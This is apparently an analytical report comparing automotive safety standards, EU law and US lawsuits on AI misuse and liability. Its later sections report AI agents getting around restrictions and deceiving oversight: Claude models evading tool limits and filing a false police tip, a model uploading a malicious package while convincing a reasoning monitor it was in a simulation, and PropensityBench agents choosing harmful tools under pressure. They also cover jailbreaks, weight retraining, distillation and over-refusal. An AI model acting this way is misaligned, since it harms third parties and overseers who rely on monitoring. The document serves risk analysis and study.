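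An engineer who excludes a misuse because nobody can measure its rate may comply with ISO 26262 and still have no answer when a lawyer asks why the company ignored it.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as misuse caused by a lapse of concentration. The maker of a defective product cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, and its liability does not shrink when someone else's act, such as a hacker's, contributed to the harm. Forbidding an act in the terms of use is therefore a weak defence if the product was defective.

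### The EU AI Act

The directive covers compensation after harm, while the EU AI Act requires some companies to consider misuse beforehand. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems", including other AI systems.

This is closer to Guide 51 than to SOTIF because it makes no exception for people who alter the system or intend harm. It also covers misuse by machines, which neither Guide 51 nor SOTIF mentions. For example, an AI agent might send thousands of queries to a credit-scoring tool built for one human clerk. The intended purpose depends on the provider's sales material as well as its instructions, so an advertisement can widen it.

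It is debatable whether the definition covers malicious use. Read literally, it does, since people predictably try to cheat and defraud. But the wording comes from product safety, which is usually concerned with accidents, and the Act deals with attacks separately in Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who exploit their vulnerabilities. The more convincing reading is that the definition includes predictable malicious use, because the drafters could have copied ISO's exclusion and did not. However, the duty in Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so it does not require a defence against every attacker.

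Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or mark exams, to identify risks, evaluate those that arise from intended use and foreseeable misuse, and choose measures against them. Providers must repeat this throughout the system's life, using what they learn after release. They should remove or reduce risks by design where technically feasible, and add controls and information for the risks that remain.

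A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because someone could misuse it, so Alder's developer would not usually owe this duty. The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. If the company behind the biology tutor started using Alder to mark school exams, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. It would have to consider a teacher who approves every mark without checking it. It should also consider a pupil who hides an instruction in white text telling the model to award full marks. ISO 21448 would exclude the pupil if a team classed the trick as feature abuse, but the trick is easy to foresee and the company can test for it.

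The duty does not apply yet, because an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, as the law firm Cooley (2026) explains. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include marking exams, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Leaseurope (2026), a leasing trade association, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI embedded in products. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval law, so Article 9 does not apply to them directly.

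### The recall of Tesla's Autosteer

US regulators have dealt with a maker whose instructions excluded inattentive users. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of Autopilot, only when fully attentive. NHTSA investigated crashes involving Autopilot and found, according to a summary by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged and that Autopilot's warnings did not keep their attention on the road. NHTSA blamed a "mismatch of weak usage controls and high control authority", meaning that the car did much of the driving but did too little to check that the driver was supervising it. The agency also considered the name "Autopilot" misleading because it could make drivers trust the system too much.

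In December 2023 Tesla voluntarily recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update that added alerts and could suspend drivers from Autosteer after repeated lapses. Tesla still let drivers turn the system on outside the kinds of road it was designed for. NHTSA then opened a second investigation into whether the recall was adequate, and told Tesla it knew of 20 crashes since the recall.

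Drivers who didn't pay attention violated the manual, but NHTSA treated their inattention as something the car's design should address. An AI developer should expect a regulator to treat misuse the same way if its users regularly do what the terms of use forbid.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 miles (100 kilometres) an hour and hit a parked SUV. The collision killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

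In SOTIF's terms, McGee misused the car in two ways. He used Autosteer outside its operational design domain, since the manual restricted it to highways and limited-access roads, and he stopped supervising it. Tesla's manual excluded both, but they are foreseeable misuse, so a SOTIF analysis should have covered them.

The evidence in the court's order shows that the exclusion did little to prevent misuse. The car let McGee turn on Autopilot where the manual excluded its use. It detected the stop sign, the parked SUV and a pedestrian, but did not warn him about them or brake. In the three months he had owned the car, it had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He frequently pulled over, put the car in park, and then resumed using Autopilot.

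Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He admitted that watching the road was his job, and both sides agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Industry guidance also let the driver decide where to use such a system. Judge Beth Bloom replied that an injury can have more than one cause. The plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent, and she let a jury decide.

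In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

The result might have been different if McGee had been the one suing. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most people who died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers themselves, and that in most states a driver would collect nothing with this division of fault. The school's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. A maker can more easily defend an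 exclusion against the person who ignored it than against a bystander, and the victims of someone who used a chatbot to make a poison would be bystanders.

Tesla has appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which several trade associations joined, presents the case for the company. It argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that the jury faulted Tesla for lacking three features that were not standard at the time:

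- a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads
- a camera to monitor the driver
- automatic braking for hazards outside the lane

The last of these could also make a car brake for hazards that aren't there, and the car behind might hit it. The brief warns that companies will stop offering new safety features if offering one makes them liable for leaving out others.

The point about braking is good, because each design has its own risks. The argument is weaker for the block on unsuitable roads, since the plaintiffs' experts said Cadillac's Super Cruise already had one. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has also asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. That limit would reduce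 punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists the appeal as pending. Tesla has settled another suit over an Autopilot death (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, 2026), so juries may decide few such cases.

### Raine v. OpenAI

In the best-known case about misuse of a chatbot, the family of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. Raine, who was 16, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which his family alleges encouraged him. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also allege that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Like the evidence about Cadillac, this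 allegation suggests that a safer design was available.

OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. It argued in its court filing that, if anything did, it was Adam's own "misuse", including "unauthorized" and "unforeseeable" use of the chatbot, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*. The company's terms required teenagers to have a parent's consent and prohibited both using ChatGPT for self-harm and bypassing its protections. OpenAI also said that Adam had significant risk factors before he used ChatGPT and that it urged him to seek help more than 100 times, according to BAM Law's *Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death*.

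The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as Carrier Management (2025) reports.

Some of the kinds of misuse OpenAI lists are much easier to argue than others. The terms of use support its claim that the use was "unauthorized", but make "unforeseeable" harder to argue, because a company that forbids a use has evidently thought of it. The 100 prompts to seek help are evidence that OpenAI tried to protect users like Adam, but they also suggest that it expected such conversations. Under California's standard jury instruction, misuse is a complete defence only if it was "so highly extraordinary" that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI has other arguments, including that ChatGPT did not cause the death. If a jury blamed both sides, California law would reduce the award in proportion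 to Adam's share of the fault.

*OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations*, a summary by the news aggregator FeedBagel, reports that OpenAI also relies on Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. It is doubtful that this protection covers text a company's own model generates.

The public record shows no ruling on OpenAI's misuse defence by late 2026, and the number of cases is growing. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation that also represents the Raines, announced three more suits against OpenAI in the same county court, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted five new private complaints in one week, along with suits by eight state attorneys general.

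Raine is also a strong practical reason not to apply ISO 21448's exclusion of harmful intent to suicidal users. A developer that had listed them as excluded attackers would find it hard to explain that decision to a jury.

### When a user commits a crime

No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot maker is liable when a user deliberately hurts somebody else, and Raine does not settle the question. A suit filed in December 2025 by the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, raises it. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the son's delusions about her.

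In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected claims that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by letting the Islamic State group use their services. The companies had offered the group the same service as everyone else, and the court did not consider that enough to count as aiding the attack. A chatbot maker could make the same argument, but a victim could reply that a chatbot composes its own answers to the attacker's questions.

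The other decision concerns the Hyundai and Kia thefts. Several US cities sued the two companies for the cost of the crime wave, and in November 2023 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss their claims. The companies had argued that they were not responsible for what thieves did, but the judge considered the thefts a foreseeable result of selling cars without common anti-theft devices. This early ruling did not decide whether the companies were liable. It shows that a criminal's involvement may not end a case when the maker left out a protection its competitors had.

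### Recording an exclusion

No exclusion guarantees that a developer will win in court, but a record can help the developer explain a reasonable decision. The record should give the reason for the exclusion, what the developer did to deter the excluded conduct, and what it told users. The table compares the evidence in Benavides with invented entries for Alder's known weakness, the method that works after about 150 hours.

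| What to record | Autosteer on unsuitable roads | Alder users who persist for 150 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Why the exclusion is reasonable | Industry guidance left the choice of road to the driver, though plaintiffs said a competitor already blocked such use. | Two trial fixes also blocked many ordinary biology questions. The team will try again by March. |
| What the maker did to deter the conduct | Warnings and lockouts, but a driver could end a lockout by parking briefly. | Reviewers investigate accounts with repeated warnings and suspend them within a day. |
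| What the maker told users | The manual restricted the roads, but an advertisement said the driver was "only there for legal reasons". | Business customers receive a notice that persistent users may get past the filters. |

The reason for an exclusion needs the most care. A rule such as "Users must not do this" doesn't explain why the developer failed to prevent the conduct. A better entry names the alternatives the team considered and the drawbacks of each, including harm to other users. If Tesla had rejected wider automatic braking because of false alarms, a test report from the time would be better evidence than its lawyers' argument years later.

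The deterrent has to work on people who want to get around it. Tesla locked McGee out 23 times, which showed that it could detect his behaviour, but the lockouts did not change how he behaved. If Alder's developer suspends an account and the same person opens another within minutes, a jury could similarly conclude from its logs that the developer detected the misuse but did not stop it.

Marketing counts as part of what a maker tells users. Judge Bloom considered Tesla's public statements about Autopilot when she decided that its dangers might not be obvious to an ordinary driver. She did so even though there was no evidence that McGee had seen the advertisement. Alder's developer would have a similar problem if its website called the safeguards unbreakable while the attacker scope described a way past them. A warning also does little to protect people who never see it, such as the pupils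 who use the tutor or the stranger whom an attacker hurts.

### When written foresight becomes evidence

Some company lawyers will advise engineers to write less, because a document that describes an attack, estimates its difficulty and then excludes it shows that the company knew about the danger. Under Florida law, knowing about a danger and failing to fix it or warn people about it can support punitive damages.

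Tesla's records illustrate the risk. In a survey it commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, about 7 per cent, thought a car with Autopilot could drive itself. Bloom cited the survey as evidence that the name might confuse people. In an older example, Edward Ivey, a General Motors engineer, estimated in a 1973 memo that deaths in fuel fires cost the company $2.40 per car. Plaintiffs used the memo against General Motors for decades.

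But even if Tesla's engineers had written nothing, there would still have been evidence of what the company knew. After a fatal crash in 2016, federal accident investigators recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla did not respond. Its cars also recorded McGee's lockouts automatically. AI developers have similar evidence in their chat logs, jailbreak reports and emails from outside testers. Ignorance is also a poor defence because the legal test is what a maker could reasonably have foreseen. In the EU, providers of high-risk systems will have to document their analysis of foreseeable misuse.

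Documents showing that a company investigated a danger and acted on it can also reduce the damages, because they make recklessness harder to prove. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court rejected a claim for punitive damages over another Autopilot crash, partly because Autopilot complied with industry standards and the evidence did not show that Tesla knew the system was likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Bloom declined to follow that decision because the plaintiffs before her had more evidence of what Tesla knew and could have fixed.

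Developers may also worry that fixing a weakness amounts to admitting it. Under US federal rules of evidence, plaintiffs generally cannot use a later fix to prove that the earlier product was defective, although they can use it for some other purposes. Those rules do not protect a risk analysis written before the accident. A company can have its lawyers supervise the analysis to keep some of the discussion confidential, but the other side can still obtain the underlying facts. Confidentiality also makes auditing harder, because an auditor needs to read the reasons for an exclusion to judge it.

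The lawyers are right to worry about records that nobody acts on. If Alder's developer promises another attempt at a fix by March, misses the date and leaves the entry unchanged for two years, a victim's lawyer will probably use that entry against the developer in court. Each exclusion therefore needs a named person who must, by a fixed date, fix the weakness, restrict access or justify keeping the exclusion.

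## Where the comparison with cars fails

Giving each exclusion an owner and a deadline does not help if the rating method produces wrong ratings. Engineers developed the method for cars, where a crash rarely kills more than a few people, skilled attackers are scarce, the manufacturer can recall what it has sold, and the product does not search for ways around its own safety controls. A developer of language models cannot rely on any of these conditions. Changing the scale fixes some of the resulting errors, but others make part of the method unusable.

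### A severity scale that ends at a fatal injury

The severity scale in ISO 26262, which ISO/SAE 21434 also follows, ends at S3, for life-threatening or fatal injuries. The scale ignores the number of victims, so an attack that kills one driver and one that kills thousands are both rated "severe".

The example risk matrix then gives lower values to attacks that are hard to carry out. A severe impact with very low feasibility gets a 2 out of 5. Alder's expert team, with its 40 points, belongs in that cell even though it wants help with new biological weapons. The Tesla theft got a 3, so a developer that addressed the highest values first would deal with the theft before the expert team.

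Suppose one attack has a 10 per cent chance of happening this year and would kill one person, while another has a 0.01 per cent chance and would kill 10,000. The expected deaths are 0.1 and 1, so the second attack is ten times worse on average. But if the first attack's feasibility is rated high and the second's very low, they score 5 and 2 in the matrix.

The matrix is only an example, and a company can replace it. There is even a precedent in the car industry for a higher class, because EVITA's severity scale went up to S4, for life-threatening or fatal injuries in several vehicles. A developer could add two classes:

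| Deaths from one success | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 (the existing "severe" row) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 11 to 1,000 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| More than 1,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

Each row covers about a hundred times as many deaths as the row above and adds two to the value. Each column adds one, on the assumption that an attack is ten times as likely with each higher level of feasibility. The expert team now gets a 6, which is higher than any attack could get before.

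That assumption is the weak point, because feasibility points measure effort and nobody has shown how effort translates into likelihood. A state that could easily mount the expert team's attack might do so at any time, or never. The extra rows keep a catastrophe from dropping to the bottom of the list, but they don't determine its exact place. For the worst harms, a developer would do better to estimate expected deaths directly, as Clymer and colleagues do, and to let someone outside the company decide whether the developer may retain the risk. A developer can correct the severity ceiling without giving up the method.

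### One attack path and thousands of attempts

Feasibility describes how hard one attack path is, but not how many people will try it. Car engineers do estimate how often faults will happen. For its most demanding level, ISO 26262 suggests fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year drive 400 million hours in total, so even this target allows almost four such failures a year.

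The same sum is alarming for a chatbot. If 10,000 people each make one independent attempt, with a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the expected number of successes is:

10,000 × 0.001 = 10

The chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995

A safeguard that stops 999 attackers out of 1,000 may be good enough for a lock on one car, but not for a service that anyone in the world can reach. If 10,000 attackers tried each year, all of them would fail in only about one year in 22,000. Alder's evidence supports a much weaker claim. All 30 of its testers failed, which is consistent with a success rate of up to 10 per cent, so if 10,000 similar people tried, up to about 1,000 could succeed.

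AI is likely to raise the number of attempts. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges in its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes NCSC chief executive Richard Horne as saying that attackers can now exploit old vulnerabilities "at a scale that was once unimaginable".

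But attempts are rarely independent, which greatly changes the result. The three cases below all have 10,000 attempts and an average success rate of 0.1 per cent.

| How the attempts are related | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people try once each, independently | 10 | 99.995% |
| 100 people try 100 times each; one person in 1,000 has the skill to succeed every time, and the rest never do | 10 | About 10% |
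| Everyone uses the same jailbreak, which has a 0.1% chance of working for all of them and otherwise works for none | 10 | 0.1% |

In the third case, nothing happens in most years, and then 10,000 people succeed at once. Universal jailbreaks make the risk more like this case. A developer that sees no successes for two years might conclude that its safeguards are strong, when nobody has found the jailbreak yet. Failed attempts also change the odds that later ones succeed, because developers patch what they notice and attackers learn what to avoid.

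A developer can fix the omission by adding the expected number of attempts to the scope and calculating how often each attempt can be allowed to succeed. If the public would tolerate one success in ten years, and the developer expects 10,000 attempts a year, each attempt can have at most a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding. By the formula used for Alder's 30 testers, supporting that figure would take about 300,000 independent attempts without a single success. Automated attackers can make that many attempts, which people cannot, but the automated attempts resemble each other and so count as fewer independent ones.

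The developer therefore has to rely partly on measures that reduce the number of attempts, such as identity checks and bans. The method still applies, but the new entry will often show that no affordable test can support the claim.

### Expertise that an attacker can rent

The car industry's scale gives points for the expertise and time an attack requires. This makes sense as long as skill is scarce and skilled work happens at human speed, but we can no longer safely assume either about hacking.

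The NCSC reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", security-testing software in which AI agents carry out the attack. They combined these with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agents worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and learned immediately from their failures. One framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

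The NCSC's findings also support the other side. None of the weaknesses were new, and the tools didn't let a typical attacker do anything that was previously out of reach. The attacks were easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. So in autumn 2026, AI seems mainly to have saved attackers time and money.

Attack expertise may not stay scarce. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test the AI Security Institute had built. Nobody had planted a flaw for the models to find. A test range is easier to attack than a company whose staff are watching, but the result suggests that expertise is becoming more widely available.

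An attack that takes an expert a month with specialised equipment scores 14 points (6 for expertise, 4 for time and 4 for equipment), which is medium feasibility. If an AI agent lets a layman do it in a day, and the rented computing power counts as specialised equipment, the score falls to 4. The scale counts skill and time as separate obstacles, but here a single purchase removes both.

Two controlled studies in biology, both published in February 2026, seem at first to disagree. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. Those who could use language models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. The novices with language models also did better than experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available. Almost 90 per cent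 of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The comparison with experts may overstate how well the novices did, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time. But the models often scored higher alone than with a novice's help, so people who learn to use them better could gain more.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested what novices could do in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared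 with 5 of the 76 without.

The small number of successes makes this a weak test of whether the models helped. People with models did better in four of the five tasks and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.75 to 2.6 times as likely. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

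The most likely explanation for the difference between the studies is that the models supplied knowledge much more readily than manual skill. They also gave wrong answers about which genetic sequences and materials to use, and such errors set novices back further in the laboratory than on a test. Both studies used models from mid-2025, and neither result can safely be applied to the much stronger models of December 2026. In particular, a developer should not cite the laboratory trial as evidence that novices gain little from its current model.

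These studies support Alder's practice of rating expertise in the harmful field separately from skill at getting past safeguards. But they also expose a problem with the limit that allows attackers a laptop and public chatbots. If another company releases a chatbot that is good at inventing jailbreaks, a beginner can do what used to take an expert, and Alder's claim may become false even though Alder hasn't changed.

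It is better to leave the limit as it is and test again whenever a much stronger public model appears, which may be well before the scope's six months are up. If the developer instead fixed the limit to the chatbots available on a certain date, the claim would stay technically true, but real attackers will use the newest model. The method still works when expertise is easy to get, but each score is valid for less time.

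### Weights that anyone can download

Alder's developer keeps the model on its own servers. If it published the weights instead, as several companies do with theirs, everyone who downloaded the weights would have what a thief would have. They would have a model without filters or bans, and they could try to retrain it until it stopped refusing.

On Alder's scale, the first person to do this might score 8 points: 1 for a week's work, 3 for some skill and 4 for rented computing power. The next person downloads the retrained copy and scores 0. A limit of 500 requests on ten accounts no longer applies, because nobody needs an account to run a copy. If one of the triggers for reopening the claim is met, the developer can announce that the claim has lapsed but can't switch off the copies.

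Car owners alter their cars too, for example by changing the engine software. ISO 21448 can reasonably exclude such alterations because an altered car is still one car. It has a number plate, an inspector or a police officer can take it off the road, and the manufacturer can usually find its registered owner. Even with the Autopilot Buddy, regulators could limit the damage because somebody had to manufacture and ship every unit. A retrained model is a file that people can copy with almost no effort, and nobody has a list of who owns a copy.

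In a 2025 assessment, the NCSC judged that releasing capable open-source models likely makes it easier to build similar models and specialised tools, for both attack and defence. Its November findings confirm that attackers use open models, but they do not show how much harm would have been avoided without those models, because attackers were also buying illegal access to commercial ones.

Supporters of open release can reply that a developer can do without safeguards by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that retraining has little to bring back. This is a serious answer, and it may be enough for a model that could not have helped much anyway. But the developer then has to claim that nobody can get dangerous help from the model, however long they try and whatever they add to it, and the tests have to include experts who retrain it on their own data. The five limits have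 no role in that claim. Attacker scoping still fails for safeguards on a model whose weights are public, whatever the five limits are set to.

Keeping the weights private does not fully solve the problem either, because a company can copy a better model's abilities by training its own model on the better one's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert campaigns to do this to Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic warns that companies have released the resulting models, which are close to the best available, without matching safeguards. It competes with these companies, so it has an interest in describing them this way. It estimates that new defences have cut the data these companies collect by about 90 to 99 per cent, leaving up to about a tenth.

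Alder's scope excludes people who steal the weights but does not mention distillation, in which someone copies Alder's abilities by training another model on its answers to ordinary questions. Each question could be harmless, so the filters might have no reason to block it. The developer can hardly be held responsible for another company's model, but it should list distillation among the exclusions and say who is trying to prevent it.

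### A model that works around its restrictions

Every attacker discussed so far has been a person or an organisation. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), its task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Nobody had asked it to deceive the police. The police found the tip in their records, marked as spam.

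Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits on its own web tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot finish a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

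Such cases count as a shortcoming of the product under the four questions used earlier to sort behaviour, because no user meant harm, altered anything or departed from the intended use. A good argument for keeping this classification is that SOTIF covers functional insufficiencies whatever their cause, and a model that breaks its instructions is not performing its intended function.

When engineers fix an ordinary insufficiency in a car, such as a camera that misses pedestrians in low sun, they can expect it to stay fixed. An AI model, unlike a camera, may try another route when it runs into a restriction, so a developer has to test each restriction as if somebody were trying to get past it.

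*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is a test built on this idea. Its threat model treats the AI agent itself as the threat actor and assumes that the agent is trying to complete its task, without malice. Each agent has two tools that would achieve the same result. One is safe but keeps returning errors, while the other is harmful and comes with an explicit warning. The researchers then add pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of money, and record which tool the agent chooses.

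Under pressure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79 per cent for choosing the harmful tool. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent when the researchers gave the harmful tool an innocent name but kept its description and the warning the same. These were simulations with 2025 models, and the safe tool never worked, so an agent could only break the rule or fail. But the developer wants the agent to fail in that situation, and agents in real use will also meet tools that don't work.

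The five factors are of little use for rating such an agent. It already has access to its own tools, works quickly and may have expert skills, so almost any attack path would get a high feasibility rating. Car security engineers can leave motive out because they assume an attacker wants to succeed. With an agent, the main uncertainty is how often it will try to attack, which feasibility ratings don't measure.

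The most serious incidents so far had a similar cause. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real.

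Anthropic found reckless pursuit of the assigned task and biased reasoning about the evidence, but no goals beyond the task and no attempt to hide. In a simulated version of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake, and this should worry any developer whose safety case relies on monitoring.

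Evidence from outside the companies is similar. KRDO, a US news station, reported in August that the UK's AI Security Institute had found unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Most involved Mythos 5, and the rest involved an OpenAI model. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, so a faulty setup did not cause these actions.

Better drafting can prevent some of this. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports that Anthropic thinks clearer statements of the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have avoided some of the milder cases in October. It adds that vague tasks come up every day in real use, so developers also need training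 and filters. A written domain that includes permissions, like the one proposed for the hospital robot, would help with agents for the same reason.

A model can also act against instructions in ways other than persistence. In what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, the model acts on a motivation of its own, such as protecting another model, and clearer instructions may not be enough to stop it.

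A developer should therefore make a separate claim about the model's own behaviour instead of adding the model to the list of attackers. Anthropic already does this. In a 2025 pilot report, it argued that its models did not pose a significant risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own actions, and excluded threats in which people's intentional harm plays a central role. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, treats misalignment as a threat in its own right and gives eight supporting claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

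A safety claim that covers the AI itself as a possible attacker needs different evidence, because the AI may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic lists this among the limits of its argument.

The car industry has begun to write rules for AI inside vehicles, but they offer little help with this. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI and vehicle safety, defines value alignment as behaviour that matches human values and "the expected human intent of the system". The two can conflict when a driver intends something terrible. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) calls the specification's few short sections on alignment sparse. The specification suggests methods such as adversarial testing, ethical frameworks and written specifications of values. Feakins and colleagues point out that writing down values often means telling the model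 in plain text how to behave, which nobody has properly tested in safety-critical products.

Feakins and colleagues tried four language models in an open-source system that turns a driver's spoken commands into control of the car. One model refused when told to stop. They connect this with excessive refusal, a side effect of training models to decline harmful requests. So a safeguard against malicious users can become a hazard in a car. A manufacturer that buys a closed model can choose a different one, change its instructions or put a monitor around it, but it cannot see or change how the laboratory trained the model, so it depends on the laboratory for evidence about that training.
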